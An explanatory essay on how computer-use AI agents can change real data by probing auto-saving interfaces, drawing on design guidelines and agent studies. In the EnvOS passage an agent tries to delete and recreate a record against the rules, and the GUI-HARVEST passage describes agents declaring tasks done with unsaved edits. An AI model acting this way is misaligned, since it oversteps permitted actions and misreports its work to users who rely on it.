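# Interfaces that save without being asked: how an AI agent can tell that trying something out has changed real data

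## What it means to save, and interfaces that do it without being asked

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by viewing the screen or reading a text description of the page, then clicking and typing. Much of that software has no Save button. Many settings pages store a choice as soon as someone flips a switch, some forms store each answer when the user moves to the next, and many document editors save every few seconds. An agent can therefore change real data when it tries a control just to see what it does.

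Suppose a user asks an agent which notification options the team's project-planning program offers. The agent opens the settings page and finds a switch, "Weekly summary for everyone", that is off. The page shows no options for it, so the agent flips the switch, and two menus appear underneath, one for the day of the week and one for the level of detail. The agent reads both and reports the options correctly, but it has also turned on the weekly summary for all fourteen members of the team, which nobody asked it to do.

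### Commits, and the three places a change can reach

The database term for what happened is "commit". In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) borrowed it from contract law, where two parties negotiate for as long as they like and then a single act, such as a signature or a handshake, makes the deal binding. A database transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect (the transaction commits) or leave no trace (it aborts). Once a transaction has committed, its effects survive crashes, and only another transaction can alter them. In Gray's example, a worker who was paid too little receives a second payment, and the first stays on the books.

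In an interface, a commit can be defined slightly more loosely as the moment a change becomes part of the data that the system keeps and that other people or programs can use. An explicit commit comes from a separate step meant to save the change, such as pressing Save, Submit or Publish. An implicit commit comes from an ordinary action, such as flipping a switch, typing, or leaving a field or page. Both kinds can send the same message to the same server.

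A change can therefore exist in up to three places. The screen state is what the interface currently shows, saved or not. The stored state is what the system has kept and will show to a new visitor or another program. A downstream effect is something a commit sets off that restoring the old value does not undo, such as an email, a charge or a colleague's reaction. Gray made a similar distinction between stored data and the world. Ordinary database operations were "protected" actions, which the system can undo if the transaction aborts. "Real" actions, which nobody can undo, included commitment itself and actions on things like cash dispensers and airplane wings.

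Suppose that in the invented example the program also emails people when someone signs them up for a summary, and the agent flips the switch back afterwards.

| Moment | Screen state | Stored state | Downstream effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the page | Off | Off | None |
| The agent flips the switch | On, with two menus | Off for a fraction of a second, then on | None yet |
| A few seconds pass | On | On | Fourteen people receive an email about their new weekly summary |
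| The agent flips it back | Off | Off | The emails stay in fourteen inboxes, and a second round may follow to announce the cancellation |

No step in that sequence looked final. The agent touched one control twice, and a screenshot from the end would match one from the beginning.

Some early evidence suggests that agents repair errors much more reliably before a commit than after it. In an exploratory case in *EnvOS* (2026), a set of tests for computer-use agents, the testers made a value in a clinic's software go wrong either while the agent could still change its selection or at submission, when the interface no longer allowed amendments. The agent re-read the data and spotted the wrong value in every run. It repaired the error in 7 of 7 runs before the commit and in 0 of 3 after it. In the three failures, it tried to delete the record and create a new one, which the rules prohibited, although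 it could have reported the problem instead. Ten runs on one version of each condition are too few to establish a general rate. Part of the gap also reflects the smaller choice of repairs after submission rather than the agent's skill, but limiting those choices is a large part of what a commit does.

### How the Save step disappeared

Databases had both kinds of commit long before most people had settings pages. In MySQL, a widely used database system, autocommit is on by default. Each instruction is then a complete transaction, and ROLLBACK, the command for cancelling changes, cannot undo it, according to MySQL's *START TRANSACTION, COMMIT, and ROLLBACK Statements*. A programmer who wants to try changes before saving them has to open a transaction first with START TRANSACTION. Even then, some commands commit the transaction as a side effect, which MySQL calls an implicit commit. These include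 creating a permanent table, changing a password and starting a new transaction. If a programmer makes ten tentative changes and then creates a permanent table, MySQL saves the ten changes too.

On screen, saving without being asked grew out of a style of design from the 1980s, when most people worked by typing commands. In 1983 Shneiderman tried to explain, in *Direct Manipulation*, why users of a few systems, including full-screen text editors, the VisiCalc spreadsheet and video games, were so enthusiastic. The object of interest stayed in view, people acted on it physically or with labelled buttons, and each operation was quick, small and reversible, with an effect they could see at once. For example, a player who steered a spaceship too far left could steer it right again. Shneiderman thought this easy reversal was why users felt less anxious. He also quoted Harold Thimbleby's slogan,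 "What you see is what you have got." If the thing on the screen is the thing itself, a separate Save command seems redundant. Apple's Lisa computer, from the same year, already saved work without being asked, according to Low End Mac.

Designers of GNOME, a free desktop for Linux and Unix, took that step for settings in January 2002. Merchan (2002), in *Settings windows and dialogs*, argued that a settings window that applies changes at once saves the user's work and time because it doesn't need Save or OK. Six days later, Nickell (2002), in *Decision*, settled a circular argument about whether such windows should have a button for closing them. Nickell decided against the button, partly because a window without buttons lets users control the settings directly instead of asking the computer to change them.

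Nickell had first run a small test with seven people who had little or no Macintosh experience. They used Mac control panels, which saved changes without an OK button, to change either the desktop background or the mouse speed. All seven succeeded once they had found the right panel. Five had no trouble closing the window; two hesitated, and one of them remarked "there's no OK button on this". The test is decent evidence that people cope with the missing button, but it has little bearing on accidental changes, because Nickell had told every participant to change something.

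GNOME's guidelines, in *Utility Windows*, call the resulting rule "instant apply". Settings windows should update values immediately, except for changes that take more than about a second and changes that have to take effect together, such as the hostname and proxy fields of a network connection. Changes to text fields take effect when the user moves to another control or closes the window. For the exceptions, the guidelines describe the older "explicit apply" window, which has Apply, Cancel and OK buttons. Cancel must restore the settings that were in force when the window opened, even if the user has since pressed Apply. The guidelines don't call for a Cancel button in an instant-apply window.

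Apple extended the idea from settings to people's documents in 2011 with Mac OS X 10.7 Lion. Apple's programming guide *Core App Behaviors* describes the ideal as keeping the document in the window identical to the one on disk at all times. In practice, the system saves every few seconds. *Thoughts on Auto Save*, on michelf.ca, points out that a document that already has a file then closes without a prompt about unsaved changes. Earlier automatic saving wrote a spare copy next to the file in case of a crash, whereas Lion overwrote the file itself.

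In the same guide, Apple acknowledges that unintentional edits reach the disk more easily when saving happens without the user's knowledge, and it describes two precautions. The system locked documents that nobody had edited for some time. If the user tried to edit one, the system let them cancel the change, put it in a new document or allow it. The system also kept older versions that the user could go back to.

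People who made edits they never meant to keep still complained. *Beware of Versions and Auto Save in 10.7* (2011) was written by a blogger who had spent more than twenty years opening documents, trying things and clicking "Don't Save". The post quotes an example from Gus Mueller in which someone opens a layered image in Apple's Preview, draws a couple of red lines on it to copy into an email, and switches to the email program. Preview then saves the file and destroys the layers. One reader objected that the old version was always there. Another replied that the system would not keep it forever, and that a person has to notice the damage before looking for the old version. The blogger had noticed the unintended changes only because other software was tracking the same files and flagged them.

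In 2012 Apple "sort of" backtracked, according to Matt Neuburg, quoted in Gruber (2012). It added a checkbox that made the Mac ask whether to keep changes when a document was closed. Cult of Mac warned that with the box unticked, unintended changes could creep in. But the system had already written to the file before it asked, so the dialog offered "Revert Changes" where "Don't Save" used to be. Apple also restored the "Save As" command, but Lloyd Chambers, quoted in *“Save As” doesn’t work as expected on 10.8* (2012), found that editing a document and then choosing "Save As" saved the edits to the original as well as the copy.

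Web pages also came to save without being asked. A classic web form sends nothing until the user presses its submit button, and the server then replies with a new page. Browsers could later send data in the background, a technique that became popular around 2005 under the name Ajax, so a switch on a web page can now write to a server with no visible page load. Colleagues and other programs also read the stored copy, so a change can affect them within seconds, whereas a spoiled file on one person's Mac tends to stay there.

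### Why designers like it, and what they assume

There are good reasons to save automatically. In *Switching to the Mac*, Pogue (2012) traces the Save command to slow computers, on which each save interrupted work for seconds while a floppy disk turned. Once computers could save without interrupting people, needing a command mostly meant that people could forget to save. Automatic saving protects work against crashes and power cuts, removes a step from every task, and lets people judge a setting by its result. For example, someone who drags a mouse-speed slider feels the new speed straight away. Even the blogger who expected to lose data to Apple's version thought it would help most users.

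Pogue's condition, though, is that people can also rewind. Shneiderman's account includes the same condition and adds that the effect must be visible. Saving automatically therefore assumes that a person sees the effect and can reverse it. Someone who flips the summary switch out of curiosity will usually remember doing so and flip it back. The assumption is less reliable for emails, even when a person is acting, and less reliable still for an agent.

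### What an agent does in front of such a screen

An agent works in a loop. The AI model looks at the current screen and requests an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result, often as a new screenshot, and the model requests the next action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this the "agent loop" and notes that it repeats without user input. The model can also request a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and only then a screenshot. Batching finishes tasks in fewer calls and less time, as Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* points out, but it also lets an agent flip a switch, type into a field and leave it between screenshots, and so miss a brief "Saved" message that a person would have caught.

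Agents also have a sound reason to try things, because they can rarely see inside the software they operate and its documentation may be out of date. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should treat what it knows about a program as a set of hypotheses and test them with probes that take little effort before doing anything consequential. They contrast this with agents that replay sequences learned from demonstrations and cannot recover when the interface changes. Their examples of probes on a graphical screen are hovering and scrolling, which are usually harmless. Flipping a switch to see what appears beneath it takes no more effort than scrolling, and it is also an exploratory action, meaning one taken to learn how an interface works or what it offers, without intending to change anything.

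Wang and colleagues worry about "irreversibility blindness", where an agent treats "Confirm Delete" like "Next". In graphical interfaces, they treat confirmation dialogs and undo commands as natural warning signs. The summary switch brings up no dialog, so an agent that waits for one will get no warning.

### Why "stop before submitting" has nothing to attach to

A cautious user might tell an agent to look around, fill in what it likes, and stop before submitting. This works well on an explicit-apply screen, where everything the agent does before pressing the final button stays in the screen state, and the user can inspect or discard it. The notification page has no final button, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly can still switch on the weekly summary for fourteen people.

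Automatic safeguards can have the same gap. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes *Veer*, a safeguard for web agents. Before the agent acts, *Veer* has a model predict which commitments the action would create for the user, such as a subscription, a purchase or a submitted setting, and then check whether the user's task authorises each one. The prompt tells the model to consider visible changes, options left preselected, and what happens on crossing "a Save/Accept/Continue/Checkout/Done boundary". The summary switch has no such boundary, but *Veer* might still catch it as a visible change if the model predicts that the switch takes effect at once.

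Agents also make the opposite mistake. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two failed runs in which an agent declared its task done while a renamed browser profile was still in edit mode, so the new name appeared on the screen but had not been saved. The fix was to count edits since the last save. If the agent declares the task done with unsaved edits, the surrounding program refuses once and sends the agent the reason, so that it saves or leaves the field. The program accepts the second declaration regardless. This is sensible when the user wants the edit, but if the agent had typed a word only to see how the field behaved, the same reminder would lead it to save the test text. To save an edit or avoid saving it, an agent first has to work out which action saves changes in that particular control.

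## Telling from the screen that a control takes effect at once

By convention, a switch, the sliding on/off control of most settings pages, takes effect as soon as someone flips it, while a checkbox waits until the user presses a button. Joyce (2018) argues in *Toggle Switch Guidelines*, an article for the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, that users shouldn't have to press Save after flipping a switch, just as nobody should have to unplug a kettle after switching it off. In Joyce's comparison of controls, radio buttons and checkboxes take effect only after the user clicks a submit button.

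Several companies tell their developers that a switch should take effect at once. The rule appears in their design systems, the collections of ready-made controls and instructions that developers build from. In Primer's *ToggleSwitch*, GitHub describes switches as instant-save controls and tells designers never to use one where a checkbox belongs, because checkboxes are for choices that need an explicit save. PatternFly's *Switch*, from Red Hat's open-source design system, also requires a switch to save without a Save button. Visa wants changes to apply as soon as the user touches the switch, but allows an exception for longer forms and settings pages.

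Most people seem to have learned the convention. *Designing User Interface Toggles for Usability* reports an experiment in which 20 people saw a switch for showing nearby restaurants that did nothing until they pressed Save. Before touching it, 17 wrongly expected to see a result immediately. When the same 20 people saw a pair of radio buttons with a Save button, 16 expected no immediate result. These figures are rough, because the participants were university people and acquaintances of the researchers, and they were asked about seeing a result rather than storing one.

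That mistake does little harm when an agent is only looking around, because it leads the agent to leave a harmless switch alone. Wrongly assuming that a checkbox will wait is more harmful, because the agent may change real data. GNOME's instant-apply rule covers every control in a settings window, so a checkbox there takes effect at once. Apple's guidance for the Mac advises designers to choose between switches and checkboxes by visual weight, with switches for larger groups of settings and checkboxes for minor ones. The shape of a desktop control is therefore poor evidence of when it saves. A checkbox in an ordinary web form is more likely to wait until the form is submitted.

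### What a Save button covers

If a settings page has no Save button, its controls almost certainly save by themselves, since otherwise nobody could save anything. But the agent has to be sure the button is missing, because it may be below the visible part of the page or appear only after the first edit.

A visible Save button is weaker evidence, because it may not cover every control on the page. Joyce tells designers not to put switches in long forms with a Submit button, since users can't know whether the switch will wait for it, and gives a screen from United Airlines' phone app as a bad example. Designers still do this, and Visa's exception permits it. PatternFly's guidance requires switches to save automatically, yet it also says designers use them most in forms. Yoast's *When to use toggle switches* describes a designer who took screenshots of every switch in the company's products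 and found no clear pattern.

Suppose the notification page from the earlier example also had a text box for the team's name, with a Save button underneath. The button might apply to both the switch and the name, or only to the name. An agent that assumes it applies to both could flip the "Weekly summary for everyone" switch, read the two menus, leave without pressing Save, and believe it had changed nothing. If the button applied only to the name, the switch would already have saved, and fourteen people would get the email.

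A Cancel button is also unreliable evidence that a change hasn't been saved. In GNOME's explicit-apply windows, Cancel has to restore the earlier settings, but web developers don't have to build it that way. If a switch in a pop-up window sends its new value to the server as soon as someone flips it, and Cancel only closes the window, the new value stays saved. The two kinds of Cancel button look identical, so an agent shouldn't rely on one to undo a change.

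### Other things to read before touching anything

A sentence beside the control, such as "Changes apply immediately", is the best evidence because somebody wrote it about that control. Primer and Visa leave room for a short caption or description under a switch's label, so that is the first place to look. Help pages are less reliable because they may describe an older version.

The text "All changes saved" is a strong sign that a page saves by itself, but it may not apply to everything on the screen. In a document editor, the message usually refers to the document, and a sharing window on top of it may have its own Save button. The absence of the message is weak evidence that the page doesn't save by itself, because many programs show it only briefly after an edit.

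Some agents read the page's code or a text description made from it. Developers can give a control the role "switch" in the code so that screen readers announce it as on or off. The role helps an agent identify a control that looks ambiguous in a screenshot, and the code normally records the control's current state as well, but the role doesn't indicate when the value saves. Developers also restyle ordinary checkboxes to look like switches. The screenshot then suggests that a change takes effect at once, while the code suggests that it waits until the user saves. An agent that notices this mismatch should treat the control's saving behavior as uncertain.

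Avatars, the small pictures or initials that show who else has a page open, suggest that the agent's edits will reach those people as it makes them. They are good evidence about a shared document, but not about a settings window open over it. A page without avatars isn't necessarily private, since a colleague may open it a minute later. Avatars, like the words "everyone" or "organization" in a label, are most useful for estimating how much an accident would matter.

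### The accessibility rule on unexpected changes

Under success criterion 3.2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, changing a control's setting must not automatically cause a "change of context" unless the page has told the user beforehand. An agent could take the lack of a warning as permission to experiment if silent saving counted as a change of context.

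W3C's *Understanding SC 3.2.2 On Input (Level A)* defines changes of context as major changes that could disorient someone who can't see the whole page at once. They include moving the user to another program or window, moving the keyboard focus, and changing the content so much that the page means something different. In one of W3C's examples, a user creating a calendar entry picks "meeting" from a menu, and fields for the participants appear. This isn't a change of context, because the overall structure stays the same.

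The summary switch behaves in much the same way on screen. When the agent flips it, two menus appear. The page can satisfy 3.2.2 even if it also saves the change and emails fourteen people, because the definition covers what the user perceives, not stored data.

A separate rule, 3.3.4, does cover stored data. According to NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4*, a page that modifies or deletes data the user controls must do at least one of three things: let the user reverse the submission, check the entry for errors and let the user correct them, or let the user review and confirm before finalizing. A page that lets people reverse a change can therefore comply without warning them first. But reversing the setting may not restore everything, as with the emails.

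### An order of work, and a default for doubtful screens

An agent can judge most screens without clicking on anything that might hold a value:

1. Scroll through the whole page. Note each Save, Apply or Submit button, which controls it sits with, and any message about saving.
2. Read the control's label, its caption and any help text. A plain statement about when the setting takes effect outweighs everything else on the screen.
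3. Identify the control from the picture and, if possible, from the code. A switch with no Save button in its part of the page almost certainly saves at once. A checkbox in a web form with a Submit button probably waits.
4. Work out whom the setting affects.
5. If the cues conflict or there are too few of them, use the default.

When the screen doesn't make clear whether a control saves at once, the safer assumption depends on the agent's task. If the task is only to look, the agent should assume that the control saves at once and leave it alone. If the task is to make a lasting change, the agent should assume that the change still has to be saved, look for a Save button, and check the stored value afterwards.

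Primer lets designers hide content until a switch is on, and PatternFly allows nested options that appear when the user selects a checkbox. An agent too cautious to touch the control can't report the hidden content unless it finds the answer elsewhere or asks the user. On a form with a working Save button, asking wastes the user's time because the agent could have tried the control without saving the change.

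As a rough rule, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *Q*, where *p* is the probability that the control saves at once, *H* is the harm if it does, and *Q* is the burden of asking. If fourteen unwanted emails would waste 30 minutes of people's time in total and a question takes the user one minute, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 1/30, or about 3%. Few screens give enough evidence to bring *p* below that. An unwanted flip of a switch that changes the colours of the user's own window might waste only ten seconds, so a one-minute question would waste more time than the accident even if the switch is certain to save.

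### Reading a switch before clicking it

Often the user asks the agent for a particular setting, such as having notifications on. If notifications are already on, the correct action is to do nothing. An agent that clicks anyway turns them off, and a page that saves by itself then stores the opposite of what the user asked for.

Some switches are hard for anyone to read. Axess Lab's *Toggles suck!* describes trying to refuse cookies on a shopping site and finding a row of grey switches with no clear indication of which were on. In the experiment with 20 people, only two correctly read an unlabelled grey switch for a VPN (a private network connection) whose "on" position was on the left. With "On" and "Off" written beside the same design, 19 read it correctly.

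A single word beside the switch helped less. Thirteen of the 20 correctly read a switch with one label that changed with its state, while all 20 correctly read the version that showed both words. The single word can also mislead an agent that relies on text, because its meaning depends on the design system. In Primer, it gives the switch's current state. In PatternFly, it describes what the switch does when on and must not change, so a switch that is off can still have the usual label, "On", next to it.

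Negative wording caused the most trouble when people had to act. Participants had to turn on email notifications using a switch labelled "Do not send me notification by email". Nineteen had read the switch's state correctly, but 18 then failed. All 20 succeeded when the label was "Notification by Email". Reading a control correctly and working out what to do with it are separate skills, and an agent can fail at either.

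### How the StaR study tested agents

Wu, Mao and colleagues measured how well agents handle these decisions in *See, Think, Act* (2025) and proposed a training method called State-aware Reasoning (StaR). They collected screenshots of phone apps from six public datasets, although one of them, Android in the Wild, supplied about 93% of the final samples. The controls included switches, checkboxes and two-state buttons.

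Two AI models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, separately labelled what each control did and whether it was on. The researchers kept the 40,918 controls on which the models agreed and wrote two opposite instructions for each. For example, if notifications were on, "turn off notifications" required the agent to click the switch, and "turn on notifications" required it to declare the task complete. This produced 81,836 samples, with 8,184 for testing and the rest for training. Exactly half required a click, so an agent that always clicked would choose the right kind of action only half the time.

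Keeping only agreed labels should make them more accurate. If two labellers are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and make their mistakes independently, the share of agreed labels that are correct is

*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)).

The team estimated the two models' accuracies at 81% and 80%, which gives about 94%. People checked 200 samples from the finished set and found that 92.5% of the descriptions of what the control did and 91% of the on/off labels were correct. These rates are decent, but a wrong on/off label reverses the correct answer to both instructions in the pair, so small differences between high scores mean little.

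The main score, exact-action accuracy, required the right decision and, if the decision was to click, a click in the right place. GPT-5 scored 37.05%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.25% and GPT-4o 27.17%. Qwen-2-VL-72B scored 66.42%, the best result without special training. But it had also helped to label the data, and the test included only controls on which its labels matched GLM-4V's, which may explain part of its lead.

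### Errors of aim and errors about state

The low totals combine cases where the agent decided wrongly whether to click with cases where it decided correctly but missed the target. Wu and colleagues also reported the parts separately, and the figures below are percentages of the cases in each half of the test.

| Agent | Flip needed: chose to click | Flip needed: hit the control | Already right: chose to click | Already right: hit the control |
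|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.91 | 15.30 | 36.14 | 3.01 |
| GPT-4o | 97.04 | 6.60 | 48.83 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.85 | 21.87 | 60.14 | 9.31 |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.21 | 53.89 | 20.67 | 6.33 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.51 | 52.10 | 64.10 | 28.67 |
| OS-Atlas-7B after StaR training | 95.77 | 62.95 | 3.52 | 1.52 |

All the untrained agents almost always try to click a switch that needs flipping, but they also often try to click one that is already set correctly. GPT-5 did so in 36% of those cases, though it would have reversed the setting in only 3% because most of its clicks missed the switch.

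Bad aim is a poor safeguard, though, because the 3% would climb towards 36% if GPT-5 pointed accurately and its judgement stayed the same. OS-Atlas-7B, a small open model built for operating screens, aimed much better than GPT-5 and hit a control that it should have left alone in 29% of cases. A miss can also do damage. The test did not record what stray clicks landed on, but on a settings page one could easily hit the next switch down.

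The aim scores for the three commercial models may also be too low, because the models received a prompt written for a different agent, UI-TARS, and had to give coordinates from a single screenshot. The figures for choosing to click are better evidence of their judgement.

### Whether prompting or training helps

Adding a few sentences that told the model to attend to the switch's state cut GPT-5's rate of wrong decisions to click from 36% to 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60% to 33%. That is a large gain for anyone worried about accidental changes. The instruction did not help Qwen-2-VL-72B, whose rate stayed at about 21%. Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting offers no fundamental improvement, which is fair for exact-action accuracy, since GPT-5's rose only from 37% to 46%.

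The team also tried putting the true state of the switch in the prompt, so that the models didn't have to read it from the picture. Qwen-2-VL-72B's wrong decisions to click fell from 21% to 8%. Much of its trouble had therefore been in reading the switch. OS-Atlas-7B barely improved, and still chose to click in 62% of the cases where the switch was already right. Its main problem was acting on the information, much like the people who could read the negatively worded switch but then set it the wrong way.

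StaR trains an agent to reason in three steps: identify the current state, work out the state that the user wants, and click only if they differ. The training raised four small agents' scores for exact actions from 44–64% to 78–80% and reduced their wrong decisions to click to below 4%. All three steps mattered. OS-Atlas-7B still wrongly chose to click in 16% of cases when trained without the first step, and in 14% when trained without the second. After full training, most of the remaining errors were clicks that missed their target.

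The trained agents chose the labelled kind of action in about 96% of cases, more often than the on/off labels were correct in the human check. That difference could be sampling error, since the check covered only 200 samples. The agents may also have learned some of the labelling models' mistakes, since the same two models labelled the training and test data.

In a live test of three of these agents on a simulated Android phone, the gains were less even. Out of 20 tasks, OS-Atlas-7B went from 2 successes to 11, AgentCPM-GUI-8B from 4 to 8.5 (completing half a task earned half a point), and UI-TARS-7B only from 7 to 8. The researchers marked only four of the tasks as checks on whether an agent would leave a correct setting alone. In one such run, the untrained OS-Atlas-7B was told to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. It misread the switch as off, clicked it, and kept switching the Wi-Fi off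 and on without finishing the task. On a page that saves automatically, each of those clicks would save another change.

### Aim on a wider range of controls

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately agents choose where to act on 2,209 screenshots from desktop programs, websites and phone apps. The screenshots covered 23 kinds of control, including 129 switches and 112 checkboxes. Each task named an exact target, such as a volume of 77.7%, and the agent had to give the point where it would act. The best agent, UGround-7B, reached the exact target in 32.8% of the web tasks and 22.8% on average across the three platforms. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 10.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.6% and GPT-4o 4.3%.

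Agents often found the right control but missed the part of it that changes the value. On average, UGround-7B located the control in 53% of cases and hit the working part in 23%. Switches were among the easier targets. UGround-7B hit the working part of 72% of switches and 31% of checkboxes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hit 54% and 22%. When a second model supplied a box around the right spot, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose by about 15 percentage points on average. A written description without the box added almost nothing.

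Every agent scored exactly zero on date pickers, dropdown menus and colour pickers, even at locating them. Ji and colleagues read this as a persistent weakness, but zeros from all eight different systems seem at least as likely to come from a fault in the data or scoring.

The benchmark also does not test whether an agent clicks a switch that is already set correctly. Its tasks require a change, and its standard prompt gives both the current state and the target, so an agent could score perfectly and still reverse correct settings.

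Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so their percentages don't show how often a current agent makes these mistakes. The distinction between aim and judgement still applies to any agent, because better aim makes a wrong decision more likely to take effect.

### How often a wrong click reverses a setting

The damage depends on how often the setting is already right. In the StaR test, it was right half the time by design, but in some jobs it will be right most of the time, for example when a user asks an agent to make sure that a security setting is on for every account.

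Suppose the setting is already correct in 70% of runs on users' accounts, and the agent wrongly flips it in 30% of those. It then reverses a correct setting in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of all runs. On a test where only half the settings were already correct, the same agent would do so in 15% of runs. If training cut the wrong flips from 30% to 3.5%, the rate on users' accounts would fall from 21% to about 2.5%.

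The program around the model can require the model to write down the state it sees and the state the user wants, then use ordinary code to compare them and block the click if they match. This would stop an agent that clicks even though it has read the switch correctly. OS-Atlas-7B misread the switch in the Wi-Fi task, so the check would not have helped there. To catch a misreading, the program has to get the current state from a source other than the model, such as the on/off value that many pages and apps provide for screen readers.

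## Filling in forms that save while they are being filled in

A switch changes value in a single click, but a text field passes through intermediate values as someone types. When somebody types 49.00 into an empty field, the field briefly contains 4, 49, 49. and 49.0. The form can save any of these values, depending on what triggers a save.

### What makes typed text leave the screen

Some pages send text with every keystroke. A search box that suggests results has to, and Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, recorded Google's site-search box passing text to Google as soon as a visitor typed it. This doesn't change any records. Typing is riskier in Airtable, an online database that looks like a spreadsheet. Airtable warns that an automation, a rule that runs by itself when a record changes, can start before someone has finished typing, so a person who means to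 enter 300 can set off a rule that reads 3.

Saving after every key press is wasteful, so many web forms wait for a pause in typing. Programmers call this debouncing. Each key press restarts a short countdown, and the form saves when the countdown runs out. The form saves once after the last key press, plus once for every gap between key presses that is longer than the wait. If the wait is 500 milliseconds (ms) and an agent types the five characters of 49.00 at 50 ms intervals, the form saves once, 700 ms after the first key press. If a person pauses for a second after typing the 4, the form first saves a price of 4. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an optional autosave setting that works this way, with a default wait of one second.

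Other forms save when the cursor leaves a field, an event programmers call blur. GNOME's instant-apply windows save text this way. It is less clear when Microsoft Access, an office database program, saves. Microsoft's *Ways to add, edit, and delete records* says that Access commits a change when the user moves to another field in the same row. Microsoft's *How to prompt user to save changes to record in a form* mentions only moving to the next record and closing the form.

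*Data buffering behind the form*, an unofficial explanation, helps reconcile the two. When the user leaves a field, Access copies the text from a temporary store for that field to a temporary store for the whole record. This fits the behavior of the Escape key, because a second press undoes every change to the record, which would be odd if each change had already reached the table. Leaving a field can still change stored data, because it also runs any code the form's developer attached to that event, and that code may save something itself.

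FileMaker Pro, a similar program, commits a record when the user clicks outside all of its fields, according to Claris' *Committing data in records*. A forum user called rob found that clicking from one field straight into another did not commit the record. An agent that clicks an empty part of the window, perhaps to close a menu, can therefore commit a record that a click in the next field would have left uncommitted.

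The effect of pressing Enter varies just as much. In FileMaker on a Mac, the Enter key usually commits the record and the Return key doesn't, so the result depends on which key an agent's "press Enter" action sends. In Access, Shift+Enter saves the record. In an ordinary web form, pressing Enter in a one-line field often submits the whole form.

In FileMaker, as in Access, moving to other data also saves the current record. FileMaker commits the record when the user selects another one, switches to another layout (a different arrangement of the fields) or changes mode. An agent does these things to look around, and may not connect them with text it typed a minute ago.

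The last two triggers need no further action in the form. A timer saves at intervals, as Apple's document system does every few seconds. A web page can also run code when someone closes it or switches to another tab. Munir and colleagues looked for such code on 15,000 websites. About 77% had code set to run when the visitor left the page, and 75% had code set to run when something on the page lost focus, as a field does when the user leaves it. Scripts from outside companies installed 81% of all the event-triggered code in the study, much of it for advertising and visit statistics, so these figures don't show how many forms save at those moments.

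### Escape, Back and closing the window

People use all three to leave a form without saving what they typed. In Access, the first press of Escape undoes only the latest change. The Undo button works even after the user has left the record, but the change becomes permanent once the user starts editing another record, applies or removes a filter, or switches to another window or tab. An agent that notices a mistake and filters the table to investigate it can therefore no longer reverse it with the Undo button.

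FileMaker's Revert Record command works only before a commit. According to Claris' *Restoring data in records*, a dimmed command means FileMaker has already committed the data, so an agent can check by opening the menu. Access shows a symbol beside a record that has unsaved edits.

Pressing Escape usually leaves the text in a web page's field unchanged, although it may close the pop-up around it. The Back button changes the page but doesn't undo earlier saves. On a page that saves when focus leaves a field, moving to the Back button can itself trigger a save. Closing an Access form saves the current record. Google Forms keeps a signed-in user's answers as a draft for 30 days after the last edit, even if they close the questionnaire. A debounced form waits for a pause in typing before it saves. Closing the tab during that wait may lose the last few characters or send them, depending on whether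 the developer wrote code for that case.

The same program can also behave differently in two offices, so an agent that saw a save prompt in one database may not see one in the next. Microsoft publishes code that makes Access display "Do you want to save?" before it stores a record, and resets the record if the user clicks No. FileMaker has a similar option for each layout.

### A test price, followed by the clock

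Suppose a user asks an agent whether the product form of an online shop shows a shipping estimate. The agent types 1 over the product's price of 49.00 to see whether an estimate appears. The form saves 500 ms after the last key, and the save reaches the server 100 ms later. The agent takes a screenshot at 2 seconds, sees no estimate, and clears the field at 5 seconds to tidy up.

| Time | What happens | On the screen | Stored price |
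|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent types 1 over the selected price | 1 | 49.00 |
| 0.5 s | The wait ends and the form sends the 1 | 1 | 49.00 |
| 0.6 s | The server stores it | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 s | The agent takes its screenshot | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 s | The agent clears the field | Empty | 1.00 |
| 5.5 s | The form sends the empty value | Empty | 1.00 |
| 5.6 s | The server stores it | Empty | Empty |

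For five seconds, any customer could have bought the product for 1.00. After that, it has no price. The mistake is understandable, because clearing a field in a new, blank form does return it to its original state. But this field started at 49.00, and the form saves whatever the field contains when the countdown ends.

The meaning of an empty price depends on the program. Access distinguishes a null value, which means the value is unknown, from a zero-length string, which means there is known to be no value. Another program might treat an empty price as zero, or hide the product from customers. If the form requires a price, the server may reject the empty value, leaving 1.00 in the database while the screen shows a blank. This is probably the worst case, because an agent looking at the blank field has no reason to suspect that customers can still buy the product for 1.00.

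To restore the price, the agent has to type 49.00 again. The 2-second screenshot no longer shows the old price, so the agent needs an earlier screenshot or a note of the value. It could have kept the 1 from reaching the server only by retyping the price within half a second, which an agent that waits for a screenshot before choosing its next action will rarely manage.

### When the agent blames the wrong action

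Now suppose the same form saves each field when the cursor leaves it. The agent types 1 in the price field, takes a screenshot and sees no "Saved" message. It then clicks the "Shipping" tab to look for the estimate there. The click moves the cursor out of the price field, so the form stores the 1 and "Saved" appears at the top of the page.

The agent would conclude from its record of actions and screenshots that typing is harmless and that opening the Shipping tab saves something. It may then avoid the tab but keep typing test values into other fields. If it tries to undo the save, it may go back to the first tab and leave the price at 1.

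The programs that connect a model to the screen can cause the same confusion. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in the tools of 40 open-source agents. In eight of the agents, a tool reported a result too early or captured the screen before it had finished updating. For example, cua reported a key press as successful before the computer had finished drawing the change, so the next screenshot showed the old state. The effect of one action then appears only after the next one. Shao and colleagues didn't study forms that save a field when the agent leaves it, where even a perfectly timed screenshot misleads because nothing has been stored yet.

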